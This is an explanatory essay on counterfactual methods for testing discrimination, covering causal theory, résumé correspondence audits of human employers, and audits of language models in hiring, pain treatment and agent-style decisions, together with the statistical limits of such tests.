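# Counterfactual examples in discrimination testing, and the objections to changing demographic attributes

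## Counterfactuals, causes and protected attributes

In discrimination testing, a counterfactual example is a copy of a case with only a protected attribute changed. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex, age or religion, on the basis of which law or morality forbids certain differences in treatment. Social scientists have long used such copies to find out whether employers discriminate. Computer scientists now run them through AI systems to test whether the systems discriminate, and add them to training data, hoping to keep the systems from learning a bias.

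To test for racial discrimination in hiring, a researcher can send employers with vacancies two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name, one common among white Americans and the other common among Black Americans. The copies form a matched pair, and the name is the cue that leads the employer to assume a race. When an employer does not call back, the researcher wants to know whether that employer would have called if the résumé had carried the other name. The answer is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if some fact had been different.

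Many people understand discrimination causally. As *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) puts the idea, someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if she is treated worse than others and her race caused it. The paper finds the same idea in correspondence audits and in a 2020 US Supreme Court decision on sex discrimination at work. The audits send out matched fictitious applications, and in the best-known one, from 2004, white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks. The Court's test was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes."

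### Potential outcomes

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out one of the two leading accounts of what such a causal claim means, which he credited to fellow statistician Donald Rubin. It starts with units, the things a cause can act on. Each unit could receive either of two treatments and has a potential outcome under each, which is the result it would show under that treatment, whether or not it receives it. In the résumé test, the unit is an employer opening an application, and the treatment is the name at the top. Y(1) is the employer's response to the white-sounding name and Y(0) is the response to the Black-sounding one, with a callback scored as 1 and no reply as 0. The effect of the name on that employer is Y(1) − Y(0).

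Nobody can observe that difference directly, because the employer sees the application under only one name. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Sending the same employer a second copy later under the other name doesn't quite solve it, because the vacancy may have gone by then, or the employer may recognise the résumé.

Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that a unit stays the same between trials, as people do when they flick a light switch twice and conclude that it controls the light. This assumption suits a computer program that scores résumés better than it suits an employer, because an experimenter can run the program from the same starting state on both copies of a résumé. Some programs give varying answers to identical input, so each copy must be run more than once. The other way is to estimate the average effect over many units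 instead of the effect on a single unit.

Suppose that 1,000 employers have vacancies. Of these, 100 would call back under either name, 50 only under the white-sounding name, 10 only under the Black-sounding name, and 840 under neither. The callback rate would be 15 percent if every employer saw the white-sounding name and 11 percent if every employer saw the Black-sounding name, so the average effect is 4 percentage points. An experimenter who tosses a coin to decide which name each employer sees will find callback rates close to 15 and 11 percent, because the coin toss is unrelated to how any employer would respond. Without random assignment, the comparison could be badly misleading. For example, if the white-sounding name went mostly to firms that were desperate for staff, part of the gap would be due to those firms' need for staff.

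The experiment measures an average, and the same callback rates would appear if 40 employers favoured the white-sounding name and none favoured the other. So it can establish that names affect callbacks in this market, but not how many employers discriminate or in which direction. It also cannot show that a particular applicant was rejected because of her name.

### Structural causal models

A second account describes how the outcomes come about. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) defines a structural causal model as a set of background factors that the model leaves unexplained, a set of variables that it explains, and a function for each explained variable that determines its value from the other variables and the background factors. Pearl, a computer scientist, developed much of this theory.

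An invented example with three variables is enough to show the machinery. Let A be a person's group, 1 for an advantaged group and 0 for a disadvantaged one. Let T be a test score and D a decision to admit. The equations are:

- T = 60 + 10A + U, where U stands for everything else that affects the score, such as preparation or a bad night's sleep.
- D = admit if T + 4A is at least 70, and reject otherwise.

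Being in the advantaged group raises an applicant's score by ten points, perhaps because of better schools, and the admissions office then adds four more.

Intervening on a variable means setting it to a chosen value from outside while leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with a constant. Setting everyone's score to 75, for instance, replaces the first equation and keeps the second. Intervening differs from observing because a score set from outside carries no information about a person's group, whereas someone observed to score 75 is more likely than average to come from the advantaged group, which scores higher.

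Computing a counterfactual about a particular person takes three steps. Consider an applicant from the disadvantaged group who scored 68 and was turned down.

1. Infer the background factors from what happened. With A = 0 and T = 68, U must be 8.
2. Change the variable in question. Set A to 1.
3. Recompute everything downstream. The score becomes 60 + 10 + 8 = 78, the office adds 4, and 82 clears the threshold.

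The model implies that the office would have admitted this applicant if she had belonged to the other group. Pearl calls the three steps abduction, action and prediction. If the evidence leaves several values of U possible, abduction gives a probability for each value, and prediction gives a probability for the outcome.

The first step makes the answer specific to this applicant, because her 8 unexplained points carry over into the imagined case. But the calculation is only as good as the equations. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) applies the three steps to protected attributes to define a fair prediction, and acknowledges that writing down the equations requires strong assumptions. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) cites a theorem that counterfactual probabilities can almost never be recovered from observational data alone, so an analyst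 also has to make assumptions about which variables affect which.

### Direct and indirect effects

In the example, group membership affects the decision in two ways. It raises the score, which raises the chance of admission, and the office also adds four points for membership itself. An attribute's direct effect is its influence on the decision when the variables in between are held fixed, and its indirect effect is its influence through those variables.

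*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) defines both notions exactly. Pearl drew on *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a 1996 ruling in which a federal appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee's race or sex been different and all else the same. The natural direct effect, in Pearl's terms, is the change in the outcome when the attribute changes but the intermediate variables keep the values they would have had without the change. The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the attribute stays the same but the intermediate variables take the values they would have had if it had changed. The table applies both definitions to three applicants the office rejected, all from the disadvantaged group.

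| Actual score | Other group, same score (direct) | Same group, score of the other group (indirect) | Both changed (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 72, admit | 78, admit | 82, admit |
| 62 | 66, reject | 72, admit | 76, admit |
| 57 | 61, reject | 67, reject | 71, admit |

A matched pair with the score printed on both copies tests only the direct route. It would detect the office's four points for the applicant who scored 68 but nothing for the one who scored 62, although she also lost the place because of her group membership. For the applicant who scored 57, neither route alone changes the decision, but the two together do. Direct and indirect effects therefore need not add up to the total effect when a rule has a threshold.

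The level at which the tester holds the score also matters. A tester who gives every file a score of 68 will see in each one what Pearl calls the controlled direct effect. This can differ from the natural direct effect, where each person keeps her own score.

Each natural effect corresponds to something a policymaker could do. In Pearl's hiring example, the average direct effect measures how the hiring of men would change if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is the difference in hiring between the sexes that would remain if employers could not learn an applicant's sex.

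Plečko and Bareinboim show why the distinction matters with a model of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely to be admitted than women in data that Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975. In the model, half of women and 70 percent of men apply to a science department. The sciences admit 80 percent of applicants and the arts 10 percent, regardless of sex, so 45 percent of women and 59 percent of men are admitted. The whole gap of 14 points arises from the choice of department, and the direct effect of sex is zero. If instead men chose departments in the same proportions as women, and every department added 14 points to a man's chances, the overall rates would again be 45 and 59 percent. Someone who saw only those two figures could not tell whether admissions were biased. A breakdown by department would settle the question here, but only because the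 model has no hidden factor that influences both the choice of department and admission.

A protected attribute can be associated with an outcome without affecting it directly or indirectly. Plečko and Bareinboim also discuss a program that predicts reoffending in Broward County, Florida, and was 9 percentage points more likely to label non-white people high-risk. Race may affect that label directly or through a person's record of prior offences. Race may also be correlated with age in the county's population, and age affects the prediction. The literature calls this last kind of association spurious. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses the same three-way split for race, prior offences and a recidivism score.

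### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law makes roughly the same distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another without adequate justification, such as a strength test that few women pass for a job that requires no lifting. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, a plaintiff alleging disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 must identify the practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

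The federal government now opposes this second kind of liability. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department published an opinion concluding that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they press employers to hire by race. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The opinion does not amend Title VII, and private and state-law claims remain available, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

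Disparate treatment roughly corresponds to the direct effect and disparate impact to the indirect one. Plečko and Bareinboim build their framework on something close to this, but allow business necessity to excuse some indirect routes. The match is only rough because people can choose a neutral rule for the burden it imposes. In *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, Balingit (2026) reports that parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, accuse their district of designing a race-neutral admissions policy to disadvantage Asian American children. A court dismissed the suit because those children were not underrepresented among admitted students relative to their share of applicants. The Supreme Court will now decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination through a neutral policy. Changing the race on one child's application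 would reveal nothing here because the policy doesn't use race.

### What kind of thing race and sex are

All of these definitions treat a protected attribute as a variable whose value can be changed. Many philosophers and social scientists hold that race and sex, or at least gender, are socially constructed, meaning that being Black or a woman in a given society depends on that society's norms and practices and not on biology alone. Mossé and colleagues list norms about appearance, wealth, location, education and criminal history among those that shape race and that race helps to sustain. Race can be constructed in this sense and still be real, as money is. Among theorists who reject this view, some deny that races exist, and others think there could be biological groups that deserve to be called races.

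If race is socially constructed, some of the facts that go with it may partly constitute it, while others are its effects. Mossé and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bird that has learned to peck at red things. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, the pecking is an effect of the object's colour. Being crimson is the way the object is red, not a cause of its redness. One can stop the bird from pecking without changing the colour, but an object cannot stay crimson without being red. With race, it is much harder to tell which facts are constituents and which are effects. If living in a segregated neighbourhood is an effect of being Black, an analyst can sensibly ask how an employer would treat a white applicant from the same street. But if it partly constitutes being Black, holding the street fixed leaves part of the applicant's race unchanged.

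### Two uses and the objections to them

Counterfactual examples are used to detect and correct discrimination by human decision-makers or machines. One way to correct it is to require that a decision rule give a person the same result in the imagined case as in the actual one, which is roughly the criterion of Kusner and colleagues. Another is counterfactual data augmentation, in which engineers add copies of training examples with the demographic terms swapped.

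Holland argued that a student's schooling can cause her test result but her race or gender cannot, because a cause must be something to which each unit could have been exposed or not. Many researchers now avoid this objection by taking the decision-maker's perception of race as the treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that perceiving someone's race is often bound up with perceiving the features that the researcher wants to hold constant. Critics also say that race violates modularity, the assumption that one variable in a causal model can change without directly changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann further argue that the choice of what to hold fixed depends on a view of what just treatment requires, so researchers cannot make it on statistical grounds alone. A separate moral question is whether some changes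 to a person's demographic attributes are wrong to make, even on paper.

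## Matched pairs that differ only in a name or label

Economists adopted correspondence audits, which use fictitious applicants, partly because of problems with an older method. Researchers had trained pairs of actors, one Black and one white, to behave alike and sent both to interview for the same job. Critics objected that no training could make two people identical. The actors also knew the study's purpose and could unintentionally steer an interview towards the result they expected. Because actors are expensive, researchers could afford only a few pairs, so one badly matched pair might account for much of the result.

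### How a correspondence audit works

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) reported the best-known audit of this kind, which they ran in Boston and Chicago in five steps.

1. They wrote the résumés. They started from real ones that job seekers had posted online, removed the names and contact details, and sorted them into stronger and weaker. Boston résumés went to Chicago employers with Chicago schools and firms written in, and vice versa, which protected the real job seekers.
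2. They chose the names. Massachusetts birth certificates from the 1970s showed which first names were far more common in one racial group than in the other. The researchers then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not read that way.
3. They assigned the names at random. Most job advertisements got two stronger and two weaker résumés, and chance decided which one of each kind carried a Black-sounding name.
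4. They sent the résumés, mostly by fax. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own phone number, with a voicemail greeting recorded by someone of the matching race and sex.
5. They counted how many applicants each employer phoned or emailed to arrange an interview.

The same résumé went to some employers under the name Emily Walsh and to others under the name Lakisha Washington, so the matching is across employers. The résumés sent to any one employer differed in more than the name, because an employer would have noticed copies.

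Between July 2001 and May 2002 the researchers sent out 4,870 résumés, half with each kind of name. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, or 50 percent of the lower rate. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by 0.4 points, so having a white-sounding name had about the same effect as eight extra years of experience.

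Most employers treated the two groups alike, mainly because they called nobody. Of 1,323 advertisements, 1,103 produced no callbacks and another 63 produced equal numbers for each group. White-sounding names received more callbacks at 111 and Black-sounding names at 46. Those 46 employers did not necessarily prefer Black applicants, because the résumés they compared also differed in other ways. But chance alone should have split the 157 unequal cases about evenly, so the imbalance is evidence that the names mattered.

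Better credentials did not close the gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate for white-sounding names from 8.5 to 10.8 percent. For Black-sounding names, the rate rose from 6.2 to 6.7 percent, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

Bertrand and Mullainathan listed several weaknesses in their study. They measured only callbacks, so they could not say how the gap would carry over into job offers or pay. Some employers may not have noticed the name or connected it with a race, and many Black Americans don't have distinctively Black names. Newspaper advertisements are only one way of finding work, and employers who hire through personal contacts may behave differently.

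### Large employers

Sending a few résumés to each of many employers shows that names matter in a market, but it provides little evidence about any particular company. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), designed a much larger audit to study individual companies. They picked 108 of the largest US companies and applied to as many as 125 entry-level vacancies at each, all in different counties. A vacancy normally received eight applications in four pairs, with a day or two between pairs. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers also randomized the applicants' sex, age and other characteristics.

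Researchers sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for the other characteristics.

That gap is 9 percent of the rate for Black names, compared with the 50 percent reported in 2004. This is mostly because employers contacted about 24 percent of applicants in the later audit and only 8 percent in the earlier one, so a gap of two or three points is a much smaller proportion of the later rate. Kline and colleagues point to two other recent audits with similar gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 points. The comparison with 2004 therefore can't show that discrimination fell by four-fifths, especially as the employers and jobs were different.

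Sending repeated applications to each company partly overcomes the limit of a market-wide average. Kline and colleagues estimated that the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. The researchers could identify 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected at most about one of the 23 to be a mistake. They found no sign that any company favoured Black names.

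On average, employers contacted men and women equally often, and the data rule out an average gap of about 0.6 points or more in either direction. But the gap varied between companies even more than the racial gap did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

### Equal averages, unequal spread

Random assignment makes the résumés equal on average, but it does not control what employers assume about anything the résumés leave out. For example, an employer may assume that Black applicants are on average weaker in ways a résumé does not show. An audit will pick up the effect of that assumption, as it should, because US law forbids employers to act on it.

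In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman identified a harder problem. It arises when employers think that one group varies more than the other in what the résumé omits, even if they assume that the two groups are equal on average. Neumark restated the argument and proposed a correction in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012).

Suppose an employer calls applicants whose overall quality is likely to clear some bar, c. Let q be the quality that the résumé shows. The quality it doesn't show averages zero in both groups, with standard deviation σ_W among white applicants and σ_B among Black applicants. A discriminating employer also subtracts something from every Black applicant, which appears as a negative number γ. The callback probabilities are then:

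- for white applicants, Φ((q − c)/σ_W)
- for Black applicants, Φ((q + γ − c)/σ_B)

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value.

Suppose an employer subtracts nothing, so that γ is zero, and let σ_W be 1 and σ_B be 0.8. If the auditor's résumés sit one unit below the bar, 15.9 percent of white applicants and 10.6 percent of Black applicants get a callback. The audit shows a five-point gap even though the employer applies no penalty. If the résumés sit one unit above the bar, the rates are 84.1 and 89.4 percent, and the employer seems to discriminate against white applicants. Large surprises in either direction are more common among white applicants, the more varied group, so they more often clear the bar with a weak résumé and more often miss it with a strong one.

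In this model, the 2004 callback rates would arise without any penalty if employers thought the spread was only about 14 percent smaller among Black applicants. A difference in spread could just as well hide discrimination. Neumark notes that early theorists of hiring thought it plausible that employers face more uncertainty about Black applicants, in which case an audit with low callback rates understates the penalty.

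How much this objection matters depends on what the audit is for. Random assignment is enough to show whether the name changed the employer's response, whatever the employer was thinking. On Kline and colleagues' reading of the law, an employer who lets perceived race influence a callback has engaged in disparate treatment, regardless of motive. The objection is much more damaging to the claim that the gap measures a penalty on equally productive applicants. It also means that an audit with mediocre résumés may provide little evidence about how the same employers treat excellent ones.

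Neumark's correction works only if the résumés in an audit vary in quality. If employers value a certificate at 0.2 units whoever holds it, then in the example above it shifts the term inside Φ by 0.2 for white applicants and by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for Black applicants. From these shifts, an analyst can calculate that σ_B is 0.8 times σ_W. Multiplying the Black applicants' term, −1.25, by 0.8 gives −1, the same as for white applicants, so the penalty is zero even though the callback rates differ by five points.

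The method assumes that employers apply a quality threshold, that unseen quality follows a normal distribution, and that employers value a credential equally in both groups. If the last assumption holds, each credential should imply the same ratio between the groups' spreads of unseen quality, so analysts can check it only when résumés vary in several credentials. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that better résumés helped Black applicants less. On Neumark's assumptions, this would mean that employers saw a larger spread among Black applicants, so the true penalty would be larger than the raw gap implies. It could also mean that employers gave less weight to Black applicants' credentials. Both would be discrimination, but of different kinds that might need different remedies.

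### Language models as the employer

An auditor can have a language model evaluate résumés in place of an employer. Because the model can evaluate each résumé without seeing the others, the auditor can submit copies that differ only in the name, and testing thousands of pairs costs little.

The first audits of this kind appeared in 2023 and 2024. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of them. Tamkin and colleagues varied people's demographic attributes in 70 high-stakes scenarios and found differences in models' decisions. An and colleagues randomized the identities on roughly 361,000 résumés and found systematic gaps, though not all in the same direction. Gaebler and colleagues found moderate differences by race and sex in how models assessed applicants for teaching jobs. OpenAI changed the user's name, which ChatGPT can keep in its memory, and reported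 in 2024 that fewer than 1 percent of the resulting differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, recreated the audit by Kline and colleagues for 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The model saw one candidate at a time and was set to give its most likely answer. Each model judged 24,024 complete pairs.

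The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, gave the same answer to both candidates in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the candidate with the white name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The pairs with identical answers add equally to both callback rates, so the gap between the rates comes entirely from the other 1,396:

(953 − 443)/24,024 = 510/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

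Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which also ignores the pairs with identical answers, to check whether chance could produce such an imbalance. If the name's race makes no difference, each remaining pair is like the toss of a fair coin. With b pairs going one way and c the other, the test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c). Subtracting 1 corrects slightly for the counts being whole numbers. Here the statistic is 509²/1,396, or about 186. Chance would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, and one above 10.8 only one time in a thousand. In coin tosses, 1,396 tosses should give about 698 heads, and 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that.

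The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs share each advertisement. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis by resampling whole advertisements, and got a 95 percent interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap almost equals the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. Gao and colleagues call the model's gap larger, but they quote the human gap as 1.6 points. The model's split decisions favoured white names by 2.15 to 1, compared with 2.4 to 1 among the advertisements with unequal callbacks in the 2004 audit.

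No later model significantly favoured white names. The table gives the callback rate for white names minus the rate for Black names, so a negative figure means Black names had a higher callback rate.

| Model | Gap in percentage points | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | No |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-oss-120b | slightly negative | No |
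| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | Not after correction for 14 tests |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | Not after correction for 14 tests |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | Yes |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | Yes |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | Yes |

The correction is needed because a researcher who runs 14 tests has a good chance of getting a significant result by accident. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 14 and accepts only p-values below about 0.0036.

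A model can have a large gap but only a weak tilt toward one name. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, at 3.01 points, but the name also changed its answer on 3,643 pairs, far more than for GPT-3.5-turbo. The gap implies that about 2,183 of these pairs went to the Black name and 1,460 to the white name, a ratio of only 1.5 to 1.

Results for sex followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models with complete data, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear gap.

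Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training after 2023, meant to make models better behaved, first pushed them past neutrality and then back towards it. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because only one model represents 2023 and the study compared finished products, not one model before and after such training. The two Llama models differ in both size and release date, so either could explain why one has a large gap and the other almost none. Still, an auditor can no longer assume that a language model will reproduce the bias of human employers. Gao and colleagues add that a gap in favour of Black names also violates equal treatment.

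For each posting, the prompts included the employer, job title, location and date, but no description of the work. Karvonen and Marks found that realistic detail can change how models treat applicants.

### Pain treatment, by label and by name

Doctors in the United States treat pain less thoroughly in Black and Hispanic patients than in white ones, and a model trained on their writing might do the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested this with case descriptions that varied only the patient's race and sex. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The researchers compared the other seven versions with the one describing a white man.

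The study tested whether it matters how a model learns the patient's race. Developers train models to be careful around explicit mentions of race, so a model might treat "a 38-year-old Black woman" fairly but still treat a patient differently because of a name. One set of prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while the other conveyed them mainly through a name, such as Greg Baker or Lakisha Washington. Each identity had at least two names so that an effect specific to one name would not be mistaken for an effect of race.

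In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. When asked to judge the pain, two of the four models repeated that number every time, and the other two did so in 83 and 61 percent of their answers. A model that copies the rating will look unbiased even if its own estimates would be biased. Young and Matthews removed the ratings and described the patient's behaviour instead.

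In the first study, four models that run on local computers assessed six cases. No difference between identities was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The second study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, as some models were tested with more than one setting. It used the same six cases, and most configurations also assessed 50 cases written by a clinician. None of its 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction across the whole study.

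Six differences remained significant under a milder correction applied separately within each configuration. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated race. Three models rated Black patients' pain about 0.15 to 0.17 points higher on the ten-point scale, and one of them also offered Black patients opioids about 10 percentage points more often. Names did not reveal the predicted hidden bias against minority patients.

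The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. When race and sex were stated, one model gave the white man the high opioid dose in 6 percent of its answers, while another did so in 93 percent.

Young and Matthews present their work as exploratory. They finalized their hypotheses after seeing the results of the first study. They drafted the six cases with the help of a language model, and no clinician reviewed them.

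### Agents

Morla and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether language models discriminate when they take actions as agents instead of just answering questions. It covers hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile appears with six kinds of name, one for each combination of three racial groups and two sexes, and the model must both make a decision and give a score.

The test comes in several versions that resemble an agent's work to different degrees. In one, the model only has to decide. In others, the instructions tell it to reason first, to stage a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to state whether it needs more information. Every version is a single request to the model, with no tools run and no further information supplied before the decision, even if the model requests it. The benchmark therefore tests decisions under agent-like instructions and does not observe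 an agent carrying out a task.

The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from four models, three of them Anthropic's, and tested 34 combinations of model, field and version. In four combinations, all in hiring, the names affected the scores by more than chance would explain after correction. Applicants with names that suggest a white man scored lowest each time, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. No difference in lending or triage met that threshold, and the differences did not grow steadily as the instructions became more agent-like.

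One of the four results also falls below the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines that flags any group whose selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Anthropic's Sonnet advanced candidates with white male names in 24 of 48 decisions (50 percent) and those with Black female names in 31 of 48 (64.6 percent), a ratio of 0.77. The rule does not account for sampling error, and a difference of seven decisions is weak evidence on its own.

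In an earlier draft of the benchmark, the researchers measured the spread between the highest and lowest of six scores, one for each kind of name. They compared it with the difference between two runs of an identical prompt, found a ratio of about 2.4, and mistook this for substantial bias. But for normally distributed noise, the expected range of six draws is 2.25 times the expected difference between two, so almost all of the apparent bias came from comparing six scores with two.

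### What a null result excludes

A finding of no significant gap may mean that the gap is small or that the test was too weak to detect a large one. The margin of error shows which. For paired yes-or-no decisions, the standard error of the gap is roughly the square root of the number of split pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, that is √1,396/24,024, or 0.16 percentage points. Doubling that gives a margin of error of about 0.3 points either side, which matches the interval Gao and colleagues found by resampling.

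The later models in their audit treated the two members of a pair differently in between 547 and 3,643 pairs, so their margins of error run from about 0.2 to 0.5 points. The null result for GPT-5.4-mini therefore rules out a gap of even half a point in favour of white names on this task, compared with the two points found among human employers. An audit the size of Bertrand and Mullainathan's has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so a null result from it would not have ruled out a gap large enough to matter to job seekers.

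Some designs have too few cases to produce a significant result. Young and Matthews's second study tested differences by randomly flipping the sign of each case's result and counting how often the average was at least as extreme as the real one. Six cases allow only 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs. Even if all six results had the same sign, that pattern and its reverse would be equally extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. A correction for seven comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.007, so no bias, however large, could have been significant on six cases. The study's evidence comes from the other 50 cases.

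Researchers who want to show that a difference is small can use an equivalence test. They choose a margin below which a difference is too small to matter, and declare the groups equivalent only if a confidence interval for the difference, usually the 90 percent interval, lies entirely inside that margin. A noisy study has a wide interval and fails the test, so weak evidence does not count in favour of fairness.

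The null result for pain ratings is strong. Young and Matthews chose a margin of one point on the ten-point pain scale, half the change that patients with chronic pain consider important, and every difference in pain ratings fell within it. They acknowledged that this margin was generous, so they tried tighter ones. On the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point.

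For opioids, the first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency departments in which 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men with similar pain received an opioid. The first study could have missed a bias as large as that 11-point gap. In the second study, 229 of 238 differences in opioid offers were equivalent to zero within 10 points, but only 170 were equivalent within 5 points.

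Even those figures make the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95 percent of the time. When a model offers the drug to nearly everyone, a small preference cannot affect the decision. Heckman and Siegelman's objection also depended on where the cases lie relative to the decision threshold, but auditors of models can address this more easily than auditors of employers, by running the same pairs with weak, middling and strong cases at almost no extra cost.

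A null result also applies only to the outcome the researchers measured. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) changed characteristics such as sex, age and disability on résumés, then ran the résumés through a ranking program. Scores and shortlists stayed within the limits they had set, but two measures of the ranking gave borderline warnings. One warning came from the neutral baseline, in which no characteristic had changed, so not every warning indicated bias.

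An audit that tests only hiring decisions can find a preference for women and miss that the same models recommend lower pay for them. For *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo gave seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, candidates with identical résumés and asked separately how qualified they were, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Overall, the models were about 14 percent more likely to hire women than men. Five of the seven recommended lower pay for women, although the gap was less than 3 cents on the dollar across all industries combined.

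## What an edit to a name or label changes

Changing the name on a résumé from Emily to Lakisha changes more than the race a reader will infer. Lakisha is less familiar to many readers, and some will also guess that the applicant grew up poorer or left school earlier. This is a compound treatment, meaning that it changes several things at once, so an experimenter cannot attribute its effect to any one of them.

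Labels have a similar problem. A tester can turn a male patient into a female one by changing the word "male", the pronouns, or both, and each edit gives a language model different text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, note that testers usually assume every version would have the same effect, an assumption statisticians call treatment-variation irrelevance. Suppose instead that changing only the word makes a model 1 point less likely to recommend a scan, while changing the pronouns too makes it 4 points less likely. "The effect of the patient's sex" then has no single value until the tester specifies which version of the change they mean.

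### Names as signals of class

For *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 people what race they associated with a series of names, and used New York birth records to find the race and education of the mothers who chose them. About 92 percent of children named DaQuan have Black mothers, as do about the same share of those named Jabari, but 57 percent of the mothers who chose Jabari had some college education, compared with 13 percent of those who chose DaQuan. Respondents read the Black names favoured by the least educated mothers as Black 92 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those favoured by the most educated mothers. A researcher who picks names that people reliably recognise as Black will therefore tend to pick names from poorer families.

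People also infer class from names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, surveyed 11,530 people about 1,000 names. On average, respondents assumed that people with Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with white or Asian names, and they placed Hispanic names lower still. When the researchers stated the person's degree in one survey, respondents still put Black names in a lower class. An Ivy League degree narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it. Listing the same education on both résumés therefore may not equalise the class that employers infer. But the surveys asked people to think about class, and an employer skimming applications may not.

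Some evidence suggests that employers do not respond mainly to class. If they did, Black names that suggest educated parents should have done better than other Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that the education of the mothers who typically chose a name varied widely within each race but had no significant relationship with callbacks. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), an audit that used 76 first names, likewise found no significant differences in employers' responses among names of the same race and sex. This test is stronger the more perceived class varies within a race. *A Discrimination Report Card* cites evidence that it varies about as much within a race as between races, but Crabtree and colleagues found that people ranked most white names above most Black names in class.

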